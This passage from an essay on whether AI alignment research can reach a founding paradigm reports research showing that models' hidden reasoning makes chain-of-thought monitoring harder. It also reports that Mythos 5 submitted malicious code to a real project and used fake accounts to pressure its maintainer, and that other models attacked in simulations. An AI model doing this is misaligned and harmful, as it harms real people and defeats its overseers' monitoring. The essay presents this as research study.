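Some evidence suggests that alignment researchers can do the same. The May forecast was partly about models that didn't exist yet, and it got the direction right, though not always the speed. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers including Pachocki looked for the causes. They found that models which predict text better after pre-training are also better at reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they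 write. They expect that monitoring models through their reasoning will get harder as the models become more intelligent. A law that gave the rate would be very useful, because developers could work out when to stop relying on their current monitors.

Researchers can also study misbehaviour directly. In July 2026 AISI was testing models' hacking ability when some of them acted against people who weren't involved in the test. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt did no harm.

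Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with bad arguments, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar things. AISI ran the same kind of simulated tests on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked without permission more often than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

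Researchers can repeat the behaviour and compare it across models and companies. The mismatch between Mythos 5's statements about an attack and its actions is also a real puzzle. A model that believes it is in a simulation might behave better outside one, but Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence anyway. The July incident supports their advice, since the people Mythos 5 targeted were real.

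None of this is direct evidence about systems far more capable than today's. Physicists faced a similar problem in 1942, when Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Nobody had built a bomb, but nuclear physics was already developed enough for his colleagues to calculate that burning air would lose energy by radiation faster than it produced it. Alignment researchers can't yet make such a calculation. That is a reason to want a founding achievement, but it hardly proves that they can't have one.

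### Trying to produce one on purpose

In 2021 Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, argued that the field should not try to unite behind a single paradigm. He considered two ways of doing so. Researchers could adopt one deep idea, such as agency, and hope that fully understanding it would make alignment easy. Shimi objected that a field's first paradigm is usually badly suited to the questions that later ones treat as fundamental, and that getting from one to the next takes decades at best. If advanced AI comes soon, that is too slow to be the only plan. Alternatively, researchers could settle now which AI systems they mean and what makes one "well-behaved". They would then make progress, but perhaps on the wrong problem. Shimi preferred to let several paradigms coexist, with some people working on the definitions while others tried to solve the problem as currently defined.

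Some readers doubted that anyone held the view Shimi was attacking. They had often heard that alignment was preparadigmatic and confusing, but not that people should hurry to change this. Shimi answered that he had heard this view in conversation. Another reader pointed out that a framework for the whole field is itself a mild attempt at a paradigm.

Both routes that Shimi rejected begin with researchers choosing what to agree on. Kuhn would have rejected them too, since in his account agreement follows a success. Shimi's warning therefore doesn't count against trying to solve a hard problem that other schools care about, but it does apply to what happens after someone succeeds. Kuhn noted that a paradigm can insulate a community from socially important problems that its members can't state in the paradigm's terms. For example, if the whole field adopted the persona account, people might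 stop asking about dangerous systems that don't resemble characters.

Kuhn's advice to wait is little help to anyone who wants a field to mature soon. In his 1970 essay in Lakatos and Musgrave, he said that, unlike his critics, including Lakatos, he offered no "therapy" for an immature field. But he added that many fields make the transition to maturity even though no prescription can force it, and that it is worth struggling for as well as waiting for.

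People have sometimes set out to found a science and succeeded. In February 1773 Antoine Lavoisier wrote in his notebook that the experiments he was planning seemed likely to bring about a revolution in physics and chemistry. He planned specific experiments on how substances take up and give off air. He won chemists over with this work rather than by announcing a revolution, because he weighed things carefully enough to show where the air had gone.

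The history of molecular biology suggests that a whole group can contribute to a founding achievement by agreeing on what to study. In 1944 Max Delbrück persuaded colleagues who studied viruses that infect bacteria to concentrate on the same seven, so that they could compare their results. They didn't have to agree on a theory of heredity or define life. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase used one of the seven to show that a virus's DNA, rather than its protein, enters the bacterium and directs the making of new viruses. James Watson, who had trained in the group, worked out the structure of DNA with Francis Crick the following year.

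Alignment's schools could copy this fairly easily. They could agree to study the same few misbehaving models, with public weights and public training data, and each could publish in advance what its theory predicts about them. Theorists who study ideal agents would have to explain how their work applies to a network that gives bad medical advice, and some would decline. The agreement wouldn't guarantee a result, or the result that anyone was looking for. Delbrück had hoped that biology would reveal new laws of physics, but it never did. Watson and Crick found the structure of DNA by building models and using other people's X-ray pictures, without studying any of the seven viruses.
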